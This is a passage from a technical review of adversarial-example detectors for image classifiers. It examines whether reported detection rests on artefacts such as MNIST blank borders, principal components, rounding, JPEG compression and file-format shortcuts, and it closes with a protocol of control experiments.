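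Carlini and Wagner also had a search fail when they first attacked the detector that randomly switches off parts of the classifier. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They traced the problem to a loss function that was poorly suited to the search, and with a different one they fooled the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

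A counterexample doesn't show that the trace is rare among ordinary attacks, and on MNIST nearly all of them seem to leave it. It also doesn't show that an attacker can avoid the trace without a lower success rate or a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner give neither figure for the confined attack on the 2016 detector.

We can estimate the cost from Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, who confined projected gradient descent to randomly chosen subspaces on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For attacks with an L2 limit of ε, the success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity:

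ε · √(d/n)

Here n is the number of dimensions of the image and d is the number the attack may use. They derive the same relationship for a linear classifier with weights w. The length of the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is the classifier's score divided by the length of w. If the attack must stay in a subspace, only the part of w inside that subspace counts, and a random subspace keeps d/n of the squared length of w on average. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation √(n/d) times as large.

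For MNIST, excluding 84 of the 784 directions from the attack should increase the perturbation by a factor of √(784/700), or about 6%. For CIFAR-10, excluding 572 of 3,072 should increase it by about 11%. These small increases are consistent with the ImageNet experiments, where success fell sharply only when the attack could use less than about 10% of the dimensions.

These estimates assume that the late components are about as useful to an attacker as random directions. If adversarial images rely on the late components, the disadvantage to the attacker should be much greater.

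### Taking the late components away from the classifier

The best case for reliance comes from Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues' *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017). They proposed training a classifier on only the first K principal components of each image. Changes along later components then don't affect the label, so an attacker gains nothing from them.

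The reasoning starts from a linear classifier. If the weight on component i is aᵢ, that component adds aᵢ times the image's coefficient on it to the score. Its typical influence over the training images is therefore |aᵢ|√λᵢ, where √λᵢ is the standard deviation of that coefficient. Two components have the same influence only if the sizes of their weights are inversely proportional to their standard deviations. If one component has a standard deviation of 2 and another of 0.2, a classifier that uses them equally needs a weight ten times as large on the second. An attacker who moves the image one unit along the second component then changes the score ten times as much as by moving it one unit along the first.

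Bhagoji and colleagues found this pattern in a linear SVM trained on MNIST. Many components with very low variance had large weights, although the first component had the largest. Keeping only 80 components made the classifier much harder to fool, even for an attacker who knew about the change. At an L2 size of 0.5, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to about 20%, while accuracy on clean digits fell only from 91.5% to 90.6%. An SVM gives no weight to constant pixels, so this gain must come from components along which the digits do vary a little.

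The benefit was smaller for other classifiers. With a fully connected network (one without convolutional filters) and 40 components, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a perturbation 1.7 times as large to fool the network 60% of the time, compared with six times for the SVM. With a convolutional network, the improvement was marginal. The researchers suggest that PCA removes some of the local information that convolutional layers use.

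Carlini and Wagner tested the defence more systematically. They trained 26 fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units, on between 9 and 784 components. They attacked each network with full knowledge of the defence and measured the average perturbation needed to fool it. The network that used 25 components was the hardest to attack, and fooling it required a perturbation nearly three times as large as for the network that used all 784. Networks with fewer than 25 components were less accurate on clean digits.

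A threefold increase does not establish that attacks rely on late components. The network with 25 components was still easier to attack than almost any ordinary convolutional network without a defence, and it was less accurate, at about 97% compared with 99.5%. So the choice of architecture matters more than the removal of late components, and comparing the two networks can't separate the effects of these two changes.

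Carlini and Wagner kept the architecture fixed to isolate the effect of using fewer principal components. They projected each digit onto the first K components, turned the result back into an image and trained a convolutional network on these images. With at least 25 components, the network reached 99% accuracy and was no harder to attack than the same kind of network trained on the original digits.

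This experiment tests whether classifiers rely on late components, something the earlier comparison of clean and adversarial scores could not show. On MNIST, removing those components left convolutional networks about as hard to attack as before, but it made the SVM and, to a lesser extent, the fully connected networks harder to attack. The digits were the same in every case, so reliance on late components is a property of some classifiers.

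However, these convolutional networks had been retrained on projected digits, so an image that fools one of them might not fool an ordinary network. The confined attack on the 2016 detector partly addresses this limitation.

### Principal components of hidden layers

A defender might hope to find more durable signs of an attack inside the classifier, where the numbers represent shapes and textures instead of single pixels. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) looked for such signs in a network trained on ImageNet. They applied PCA to the outputs of its first fully connected layer, using 50,000 clean images and 4,000 adversarial ones.

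The pattern resembles the one Hendrycks and Gimpel found in pixels. The first two components did not separate the two sets. Along components near the end of the ranking, some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean, while clean images looked like draws from a normal distribution. Adversarial images also varied less than clean ones along the first 500 to 700 components. Blank borders can't explain this, because the images were photographs and PCA was applied to a hidden layer.

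Li and Li built a detector on these late components, and it separated the two sets with more than 99% accuracy. But the late components contribute almost nothing to the classification, so Li and Li abandoned the detector, reasoning that an attacker who knew of it could remove the trace and still fool the classifier. Carlini and Wagner demonstrated the same weakness in the pixel version a few months later.

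Li and Li's published detector instead uses statistics from the convolutional layers, including PCA coefficients, extreme values and percentiles. It works as a cascade, in which the first stage clears images that look clean and passes the rest to the next layer's stage. In early tests, the first stage cleared more than 80% of clean images without clearing any adversarial ones. Against an older attack that also searches for a small perturbation, the full cascade classified about 91% of images correctly on one ImageNet network and 83% on another.

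Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector and trained it on images from their own stronger attack. The first stage flagged 62% of adversarial images and 37% of clean ones on MNIST, and 56% and 40% on CIFAR-10. A detector that guesses at random flags the same share of both, so the trace had almost disappeared. Unfamiliarity with the attack can't explain this, because the detector had trained on the same kind of image.

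They also report that the full cascade flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. These figures are harder to interpret because the cascade they tested rejects an image if any stage flags it, whereas the original design counts an image as adversarial only if every stage flags it.

The new tests changed the attack, but they also used smaller images and different networks from the original ImageNet tests. Li and Li tried a second attack on ImageNet, DeepFool, which also looks for a minimal change. After retraining on DeepFool images, the detector kept an AUROC above 90%. Their trace is clearly weak on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but nobody in this exchange tested that attack on the ImageNet networks where the trace was strong.

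### A trace of where the attack stops

Jere and colleagues' detector is a clearer example of an attack artefact. It uses the number of an ImageNet picture's own principal components that the classifier needs to settle on a label, and the classifier's confidence at that point. The detector was right 94.8% of the time on average when they trained and tested it on the same combination of attack and network, and almost as often when the training and test combinations differed. They concluded that the method works regardless of the type of attack.

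They had tried three attacks: DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and one that alters as few pixels as possible. All three look for a small change just enough to flip the label, whereas the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent use up a fixed perturbation budget.

Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, repeated the experiment with a wider range of attacks. They used 400 ImageNet pictures to train the detector and 100 to test it. The table shows how often a simple version of the detector (a logistic regression on the two numbers) was right on the test pictures. The last column shows how often the correct label had the classifier's second-highest score after the attack.

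| Attack | Setting | Detector correct | Correct label in second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.03 | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.1 | 64.0% | 2.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.5 | 81.0% | 1.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.01 | 79.5% | 10.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.05 | 58.5% | 0.6% |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 83.5% | 8.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.1 | 84.5% | 6.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | – | 99.0% | 96.4% |

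The detector caught the Carlini-Wagner attack almost perfectly, as in the original study. Its accuracy was only 58.5% to 81% against the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Gupte and colleagues explain the difference by where each attack stops. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises its perturbation, so it stops just past the decision boundary. It lowers the correct label's score and raises one wrong label's score until the wrong label is barely ahead. Removing a few principal components then changes the image enough to reverse that order, and in their test this restored the correct label for every Carlini-Wagner image. The fast gradient sign method changes many scores at once and can push the image well past the boundary, so the label is more stable.

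The same account explains the detector's second number. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, and equal scores get equal probabilities. If two labels are almost tied, neither can get much above 50%. The top label for a clear photograph often gets a higher probability, so low confidence is another sign that the attack stopped at the boundary.

The results for projected gradient descent fit this account well. The detector was right 79.5% of the time for the smaller perturbation and only 58.5% for the larger one. The account predicts this drop, because a larger budget can take the image further past the boundary. If the trace came from the amount of noise in the picture, the larger perturbation should have been easier to detect. The fast gradient sign result at 0.5 doesn't fit the account, but that attack changes pixels by half the brightness range, which anyone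 could see.

DeepFool's results are harder to explain because it is also designed to stop near the boundary, so its images should be about as easy to detect as the Carlini-Wagner attack's. However, the correct label ranked second for fewer than 9% of DeepFool images, which suggests that they did not stop just past the boundary between the correct label and the new one. The settings or the software may have pushed them further.

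The accuracies in the table come in steps of half a percentage point, so each is probably based on only 200 decisions, one for each clean picture and one for its adversarial version. The standard error on 58.5% is then about 3.5 points, and the true figure could be close to chance. The detector also did better on the test pictures than on the training pictures in seven of the eight rows, by 11.5 points in one case. This is unusual and suggests that the 100 test pictures were easier than the rest. Neither the small samples nor easier test pictures could produce the gap between 99% and 58.5%.

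A more direct test of this account would keep the Carlini-Wagner attack and change only its confidence setting, κ, which controls how far ahead the wrong label must be. The detector should get worse as κ rises. Neither team reports trying this, but Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, did it for another detector, which looks at how an image's nearest neighbours are spaced in the classifier's hidden layers. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, with r_k the largest, the detector computes

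LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/r_k)]

The result is large when the neighbours all lie at about the same distance, which is typical in a space with many dimensions. The detector learns what values to expect from clean and adversarial images.

Lu and colleagues retrained the detector for each value of κ, so it always knew the attack and the setting. These are the shares of Carlini-Wagner images that it caught:

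| κ | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% |
| 20 | 43% | 37% |
| 30 | 43% | 31% |
| 40 | 40% | 49% |

On CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell by more than half when the attack pushed images further past the boundary, although the dataset, classifier and attack algorithm stayed the same. Training the detector on all five settings together did not help, as it then caught less than 46% of the images at each setting. A high detection rate for the Carlini-Wagner attack may therefore apply only to κ = 0.

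Distance from the boundary doesn't fully explain this detector's results. Lu and colleagues also tested a variant of the attack that favours changes to fewer pixels. In one version, the detector caught 43% of the variant's CIFAR-10 images at κ = 0 and 60% at κ = 10, so the images closest to the boundary were harder to detect.

The border trace on MNIST is different because it does not depend on where the attack stops. The fast gradient sign method, the iterative attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack all leave it, even though they stop in very different places. It is both a dataset artefact and an attack artefact, because it appears only when the dataset has blank pixels and the attack changes them. Testing more attacks on MNIST would have made the trace look intrinsic until someone tried an attack that did not change the late components.

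### Training on one attack and testing on others

Recent work often checks for attack artefacts by training a detector on one attack and testing it on others. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes 16 such tests with four sources of adversarial images, and its best detector was right 95.2% of the time overall. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method was right 99.8% of the time on other gradient attacks. On a less similar attack, its macro-F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 99.3% to 84.4%.

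These results rule out a trace specific to one attack, but not a trace shared by similar attacks. Several of the gradient attacks in the second study are variants of the fast gradient sign method, so they can share an artefact. The cross-attack tests of Jere and colleagues had the same weakness, since all three of their attacks looked for a small change.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, used a more varied set of attacks. Their detector uses a model trained on pictures and captions to measure how strongly an image matches a list of general text descriptions. They trained the detector on images made with projected gradient descent and tested it on four other attacks, including one that warps the image instead of adding noise. The AUROC ranged from 90.1% to 99.8% across three datasets of photographs and three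 networks.

Part of the signal was still specific to the attack. On CIFAR-10 with one of the networks, a detector trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack had an AUROC of 99.6% against that attack, while one trained on projected gradient descent had an AUROC of 90.4% against it. The second detector therefore scored the clean image higher than the adversarial one in 9.6% of pairs, compared with 0.4% for the first.

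Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested the detector against attacks that took it into account. Its AUROC, averaged over three attacks, was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another set of photographs. These attacks searched for adversarial images without the trace, unlike the four attacks in the transfer test.

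## Controls: noise, rounding, compression and background

An attack changes an image in ways that have nothing to do with fooling a classifier. It adds noise, it may leave pixel values that no scanner would produce, and someone may later save the image in a different format. A detector could respond to any of these changes. To test for this, a control applies the same treatment to clean images without the attack, and if the gap between clean and attacked images disappears, the treatment caused it.

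### Random noise of the same size

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, made a noisy image for every adversarial one. They added Gaussian noise to every pixel for the fast gradient sign method and an iterative attack, scaled so that its mean L2 size matched the attack's. Their other two attacks push a limited number of pixels to black or white, so for these they flipped the same number of pixels at random. The detector's task was to separate the adversarial images from a pool of clean and noisy ones.

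Their detector combines the kernel density and random switching-off scores, which Carlini and Wagner later tested separately. The switching-off score measures how much the classifier's output varies between runs:

U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ‖ŷₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) · Σ ŷₜ‖²

Here ŷₜ is the list of label probabilities on run t, and there are T = 50 runs. If two runs give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), U is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. If both give (0.9, 0.1), U is zero. A logistic regression combines the two scores. It was trained only on clean and adversarial images, so it could not learn what random noise looks like.

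The AUROC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. An AUROC against a mixed pool is a weighted average of the AUROCs against its parts. If at least half of the pool was noisy, the AUROC against noisy images alone must have been at least 85% on MNIST, 71% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on SVHN. The detector therefore does more than separate disturbed images from undisturbed ones. The PCA detector would almost certainly fail this control on MNIST, because random noise also brightens constant pixels.

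Feinman and colleagues also compared each adversarial digit with its own clean and noisy versions. The table shows how often the adversarial digit had the higher uncertainty or the lower density.

| Attack on MNIST | More uncertain than clean | More uncertain than noisy | Less dense than clean | Less dense than noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 92.2% | 79.5% | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| Iterative, stops at the boundary | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
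| Iterative, continues past it | 60.7% | 35.6% | 90.5% | 86.7% |
| Saliency map (changes few pixels) | 98.7% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner (changes few pixels) | 98.5% | 96.6% | 98.4% | 97.5% |

The comparison with noisy digits matters most for the iterative attack that continues past the boundary. The classifier is slightly more uncertain on this attack's images than on clean digits, but it is usually even more uncertain on noisy digits, so high uncertainty does not indicate this attack. When the same attack was used on CIFAR-10, the classifier was less uncertain on the attacked image than on the clean original 96% of the time.

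The noise matched the attack's average size but not its pattern. A detector that responds to the sharp jumps produced by taking the sign of a gradient could therefore pass the control. A detector that responds to any classifier mistake could also pass, because the classifier still labels most of the noisy images correctly. Feinman and colleagues started only from images that the classifier got right. Adding ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong would show whether the detector responds to attacks or to errors in general.

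### Whole numbers and fractions

Image files normally store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, but attack programs calculate with fractions and may return a value such as 37.4. If a researcher compares this output with images straight from the dataset, a rule based on fractional values will separate the two sets perfectly. The rule stops working once someone saves the adversarial images in an ordinary image file.

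Rounding can also undo the attack. For example, it removes a change of 0.3 grey levels at every pixel. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) calculates that, on average, rounding shrinks very small perturbations and slightly enlarges bigger ones. In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) showed in theory and experiment that simple rounding often leaves an image that no longer fools the classifier, and they designed a more careful way of rounding that keeps the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only after rounding. They restored attacks that rounding had undone with a search that changes one pixel at a time, which never failed in their tests.

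A change of even a hundredth of a grey level at one constant MNIST pixel would trigger the PCA detector, so fractional pixel values can matter. However, they do not explain the 2016 result, because Hendrycks and Gimpel's fast gradient sign step was exactly ten grey levels, which kept whole-number pixel values whole.

Other detectors come from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. Hiding a message changes many pixels slightly, much as an attack does. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed two sets of steganalysis features for detecting attacks, one with 686 numbers per image and one with 34,671. Both describe how pixels relate to their neighbours. The larger set predicts each pixel from those around it, rounds the prediction errors and counts how often each combination of four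 adjacent errors occurs.

Bonnet and colleagues repeated this approach on ImageNet pictures with whole-number pixels in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020). They could not reproduce the strong results that Liu and colleagues reported with the larger feature set. Against four attacks, that feature set caught between 65% and 80% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 5%. They suggest that their attacks were finer or that rounding made the difference, but they did not test which.

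SRNet, a neural network designed to find hidden messages, did much better. After training on 15,651 pairs of clean and fast gradient sign images, it detected 93% to 95% of the images from each of the four attacks. The perturbations were tiny. For L2-limited projected gradient descent, their mean L2 size was 84 grey levels over 150,528 pixel values. If every changed value moved by one level, fewer than 5% of the values changed. SRNet's detection rate is strong evidence that attacks leave a trace in real image files.

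But the attacker can choose whether to round each fractional value up or down, as long as the label stays wrong. Bonnet and colleagues borrowed rules from steganography to choose the changes that are hardest to detect. The best rule, GINA, favours changes that agree with those at neighbouring pixels and in other colour channels.

| Rounding after the attack | Fools the classifier | Mean L2 size, in grey levels | SRNet detects |
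|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that keeps the wrong label | 88.0% | 84 | 93.3% |
| GINA, two values allowed per pixel | 88.0% | 168 | 44.2% |
| GINA, four values allowed per pixel | 88.2% | 232 | 20.7% |

The attack succeeded just as often while SRNet's detection rate fell by more than three quarters, so most of what SRNet detected was unnecessary for fooling the classifier. The drop in detection came with a perturbation nearly three times as large, though still invisible. SRNet had not trained on images rounded in this way, and a retrained version might detect more of them.

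The comparison also lacks a noise control. SRNet was designed to detect hidden messages in pictures that have not been attacked, so a high detection rate shows that the pictures were altered, but not that the alterations are adversarial.

The same gap appears in *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018), a study of MNIST by researchers in multimedia forensics. They predicted each pixel from its eight neighbours, adding half of each neighbour at the sides and subtracting a quarter of each neighbour at the corners. The score was an average of the prediction errors, with more weight on smooth areas. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 training digits, and no clean test digit exceeded it.

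They tested projected gradient descent against two networks that Mądry and colleagues had released, one with ordinary training and one trained on adversarial images. These are the shares of adversarial digits that the filter caught:

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary network | Network trained on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
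| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |

Fractional grey levels can't explain these results, because a change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels. But the filter predicts pixels most easily in MNIST's blank background, so part of the trace may come from there. The trace also depends on the classifier. With the same digits, attack algorithm and perturbation limit of 0.3, the filter caught every attack on one network and almost none on the other. Schöttle and colleagues report that attacks on the second network change pixels more evenly, which makes each pixel easier to predict from its neighbours.

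The comparison images were all clean, so it is unclear whether random noise would trigger the filter. It might not, because the score averages positive and negative errors, which would largely cancel if the noise were independent across pixels.

### Compression history

Most photographs in image datasets were JPEG files at some point. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a step size listed in a table in the file. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

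Suppose the step for one pattern is 16 and a photograph contains 48 units of it. If an attack adds 5 units, compressing the picture again rounds 53 back to 48 and removes the change. If the attack adds 9 units, 57 rounds to 64 and the change grows from 9 to 16. *Feature Distillation* (2018) bases a defence on this rounding, with steps chosen to remove perturbations without adding errors like the one in the second case.

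Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, supposed that natural pictures lie in a small "data subspace" inside a larger set of pictures that JPEG compression can produce. They thought that a perturbation probably pushes a picture out of both, and that compression might bring it back. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with the fast gradient sign method and compressed the resulting pictures at quality 75.

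| Step size, in grey levels | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after compression | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

Accuracy on clean pictures was 58%. Compression therefore undid most of the damage from the smallest step but little from the largest, as the rounding example suggests.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well as compression. They calculated how compression changed each pixel, shuffled those changes to random positions and added them to the adversarial picture. With a step of one grey level, the shuffled changes lowered accuracy from 23% to 7%, whereas compression raised it to 48%. The two disturbances contain exactly the same numbers, so their arrangement must matter. They did not report how shuffled changes affected accuracy on clean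 pictures, so it is unclear how much of the fall was ordinary damage from noise.

The geometric explanation is less certain. Dziugaite and colleagues rescaled and cropped the pictures before attacking them, which broke their alignment with the original 8 by 8 blocks. So even the clean pictures were no longer exact products of JPEG compression, and compressing them again slightly lowered the classifier's confidence. The researchers say they do not understand why compression reverses small perturbations.

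Compression can also help identify which attack was used, which is further evidence that attacks leave recognisable artefacts. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) uses JPEG to estimate the perturbation when the clean original is unavailable, and identifies the attack from that estimate with 85.05% accuracy.

Compression leaves clean photographs with unusually little fine detail, which could mislead a detector of adversarial images. Any later edit could restore some of that detail, even a harmless change of brightness saved without compression. This could explain part of the gap in the late components of photographs. Compressing the clean and adversarial sets again with the same settings would test the idea, but the attack must still work afterwards, because otherwise the test compares clean pictures with failed attacks.

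### Pixels that are nearly black or white

Most pixels in MNIST are close to fully black or fully white, so a classifier can round each one to the nearer extreme with almost no loss. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tried this with a threshold of 0.5 in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They attacked each network with many methods and counted a digit as correct only if every attack failed.

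| Limit on the attack | Ordinary network | With thresholding | Mądry and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| 0.3 per pixel | 0% | 64% | 88% |
| L2 size of 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% |
| 12 changed pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% |

Thresholding raises accuracy from 0% to 64% when the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3. The threshold is 0.5, so the attacker can only switch pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, and MNIST has few of these.

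An L2 limit allows larger changes at fewer pixels than an L∞ limit does. An attacker can raise nine black pixels by 0.5 each for an L2 size of √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5. Thresholding then turns all nine fully white, which doubles the perturbation's size to 3. This is why thresholding gives no protection against L2 attacks. Its success against L∞ attacks depends on both MNIST's pixel values and how the perturbation is measured.

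Thresholding also makes it easier to train a robust network. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that networks with a built-in threshold needed far fewer MNIST digits to learn to resist attacks that limit the change to each pixel. But thresholding can remove changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives examples of altered images that people read as a different digit but that thresholding makes identical to the original.

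Some detectors rely on the same property. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) describes a detector that rounds pixel values to a few levels. Two levels worked best on MNIST, but more complicated pictures needed four or six. The detector's F1 score was 85.8% for the most complicated pictures and 95.7% for the rest.

On MNIST, a detector could also count dark grey pixels. A fast gradient sign step of 0.1 turns many black pixels dark grey, whereas a clean digit has dark grey pixels mainly at the edges of its strokes. Thresholding both sets at 0.5 first would make the counts match. It would also return every border pixel raised by less than half the range to zero, so the PCA detector would lose its border trace too.

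When a classifier converts pixels to binary codes, random noise and deliberate attacks need separate tests, because an attacker can look for the pixels nearest a threshold. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) runs both tests on MNIST classifiers of this kind. It first measures their stability under random changes, then attacks them with searches for changes that would push inputs across the thresholds.

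### Background pixels in a density model

Similar controls have changed how researchers interpret detectors built for other purposes, such as recognising inputs unlike the training data. An example of such an input is a handwritten digit given to a system for sorting clothes. A natural way to detect these inputs is to train a density model, which estimates how probable each image is, and flag the improbable ones.

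In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained such a model on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST and tested it on MNIST digits. The AUROC was 9.1%, far worse than guessing, because the model assigned higher probability to digits than to clothes. Earlier researchers had seen this failure, but Ren and colleagues found a likely cause. The model's score correlated at 0.85 with the share of zero-valued pixels in the image.

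The model multiplies one probability per pixel, so the logarithm of its score is a sum over pixels. Suppose it gives a blank pixel a probability of 0.99, which adds −0.01 to the sum, and a pixel in a textured area 0.05, which adds −3.0. A digit with 600 blank pixels and 184 textured ones then has a log score of about −560, while a shirt with 400 blank pixels and 384 textured ones has about −1,150. The digit's score is higher because it has more background, even if its shape is just as hard for the model to predict.

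Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 90.9%. A researcher who saw only that figure might have concluded that the model recognised unfamiliar shapes, when the score mostly measured the amount of black in the image.

Ren and colleagues corrected for the background with a second model. They trained it on clothing pictures with randomly replaced pixels, which destroys the shapes but keeps the general statistics. The new score is

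LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p is the original model and p₀ is the background model. If both models predict blank pixels equally well, those pixels cancel and only the shapes count. The AUROC rose from 9.1% to 99.6%. Over ten training runs, the mean was 99.4%, or 97.3% without an extra penalty on large weights in the background model.

The same problem appeared in bacterial DNA, where the density model's score depended heavily on the share of G and C in the sequence. The correction raised the AUROC for recognising unfamiliar bacteria from 62.6% to 75.5%. The smaller gain suggests that background statistics were only part of the problem there.

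The explanation is better supported than the size of the improvement. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that an attempt to reproduce the likelihood-ratio results on Fashion-MNIST with the released code failed. Ren and colleagues also used a third dataset of unfamiliar images to choose their settings. But the correlation with blank pixels does not depend on those settings, and maps of the scores show that background pixels dominate the original model's result.

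Later work still uses the ratio but with different inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) detects unfamiliar objects within a picture by comparing how probable each pixel's features are under familiar and unfamiliar data. A separate set of outliers represents the unfamiliar data.

### Fake or JPEG?

Detectors of AI-generated pictures have had a similar problem with file formats. GenImage, a large benchmark, pairs photographs from ImageNet with the output of eight image generators. The photographs are JPEGs, most saved at quality 96, while the generated pictures are PNGs, which lose no detail when compressed.

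In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) first compressed the generated pictures. Detectors trained on GenImage then classified many of them as real, even at JPEG quality 95, and one trained on pictures from the generator BigGAN classified all of its targets as real at that quality. This result alone does not prove that the detectors had learned to recognise JPEG files, because compression could have destroyed the traces left by the generator.

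They therefore compressed real photographs from an uncompressed collection, which have no generator traces to lose. A detector trained on pictures from Midjourney gave these results:

| Format of the real photographs | Correctly classified as real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

The photographs were just as real as before, so the detector must have been using compression as a cue. Picture size had a similar effect. Each generator produces pictures of one size, and several detectors made more mistakes on real photographs close to that size.

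Grommelt and colleagues then removed the differences from the training data. They used only photographs saved at quality 96 and compressed the generated pictures to the same quality. For pictures compressed at quality 95, average accuracy across all the generators rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. When they also matched the picture sizes, average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. The training set was less than a quarter of its original size.

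This outcome differs from the one on MNIST, where removing the last 74 components left little of the gap. Here the control exposed a shortcut, and detectors trained without it learned a more useful signal. The researchers had expected the shortcut to help detectors recognise other generators, since every part of GenImage shares the difference in compression. They suggest that matched training made the detectors rely on traces of the generators instead. But other differences remain. For example, Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from a different collection than GenImage's real photographs, and a detector might learn to tell the collections apart.

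Researchers soon began building the control into their tests. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) gives separate results for datasets in which both classes are uncompressed. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a version of GenImage with matched compression. It also tests on fakes generated from descriptions of real pictures, so that both classes show similar content. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), every picture goes through the same saving procedure with identical JPEG tables.

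The problem persists. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which all the real pictures share one JPEG table and all the generated ones share another, so a program could separate them perfectly by reading only the file headers. Several detectors did badly on a second set, made of screenshots. The paper notes that they may have failed because the screenshots lacked the compression cue, or because the detectors do not transfer to new kinds of picture.

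*BIAS-ID* (2026) measures how a detector's scores change as compression increases. Two recent detectors, AIDE and SPAI, gave lower scores to JPEG-compressed pictures, making a "real" label more likely. Accuracy alone may not reveal this shift, because more correct answers on real pictures can offset more mistakes on generated ones. Some detectors that handled JPEG well were much more sensitive to WebP, so training on one kind of compression may not protect against another.

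Matching formats sometimes removes only part of the effect. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examines a detector whose AUROC rose by 0.022 when its test pictures were compressed to quality 50. Saving both classes at quality 95 first halved the rise to 0.011. Almost all of the remaining rise came from BigGAN pictures, whose AUROC went from 0.879 to 0.979. These pictures start at low resolution, and enlarging them makes them react unusually to compression.

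JPEG AI, a new format, compresses photographs with a neural network, so a real photograph can carry traces of AI processing and may be mistaken for a generated picture. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) proposes ways to tell the two apart.

### A protocol for a new gap

Suppose someone finds a gap between clean MNIST digits and digits altered by a fast gradient sign step of ten grey levels. Four controls would test the explanations above, and recalculating the AUROC after each one would show which explanation accounts for the gap.

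1. Try trivial rules on the raw images. Look for ink in constant pixels, fractional values, unusual numbers of dark grey pixels, and differences in file format or picture size. If one of these rules separates the sets as well as the detector does, the detector's score is no evidence of anything subtler. On MNIST, the rule for constant pixels should come close to 100%.

2. Mask the constant pixels. Set all 67 to zero in both sets, check that the altered digits still fool the classifier, and fit PCA again on the other 717 pixels. Drop any component that still has zero variance, since a combination of pixels can be constant too. This removes the strictly blank border as an explanation. A stricter mask, covering the 262 pixels that vary by less than ten grey levels, tests whether nearly constant pixels produce what is left.

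3. Add random noise of equal size to the clean digits. Here that means raising or lowering each unmasked pixel by ten grey levels at random. Black pixels cannot get darker, so compare the sizes after clipping and adjust the noise if they differ. Keep only noisy digits that the classifier still labels correctly, and use them as the comparison set. This removes the explanation that any disturbance of that size would set off the detector.

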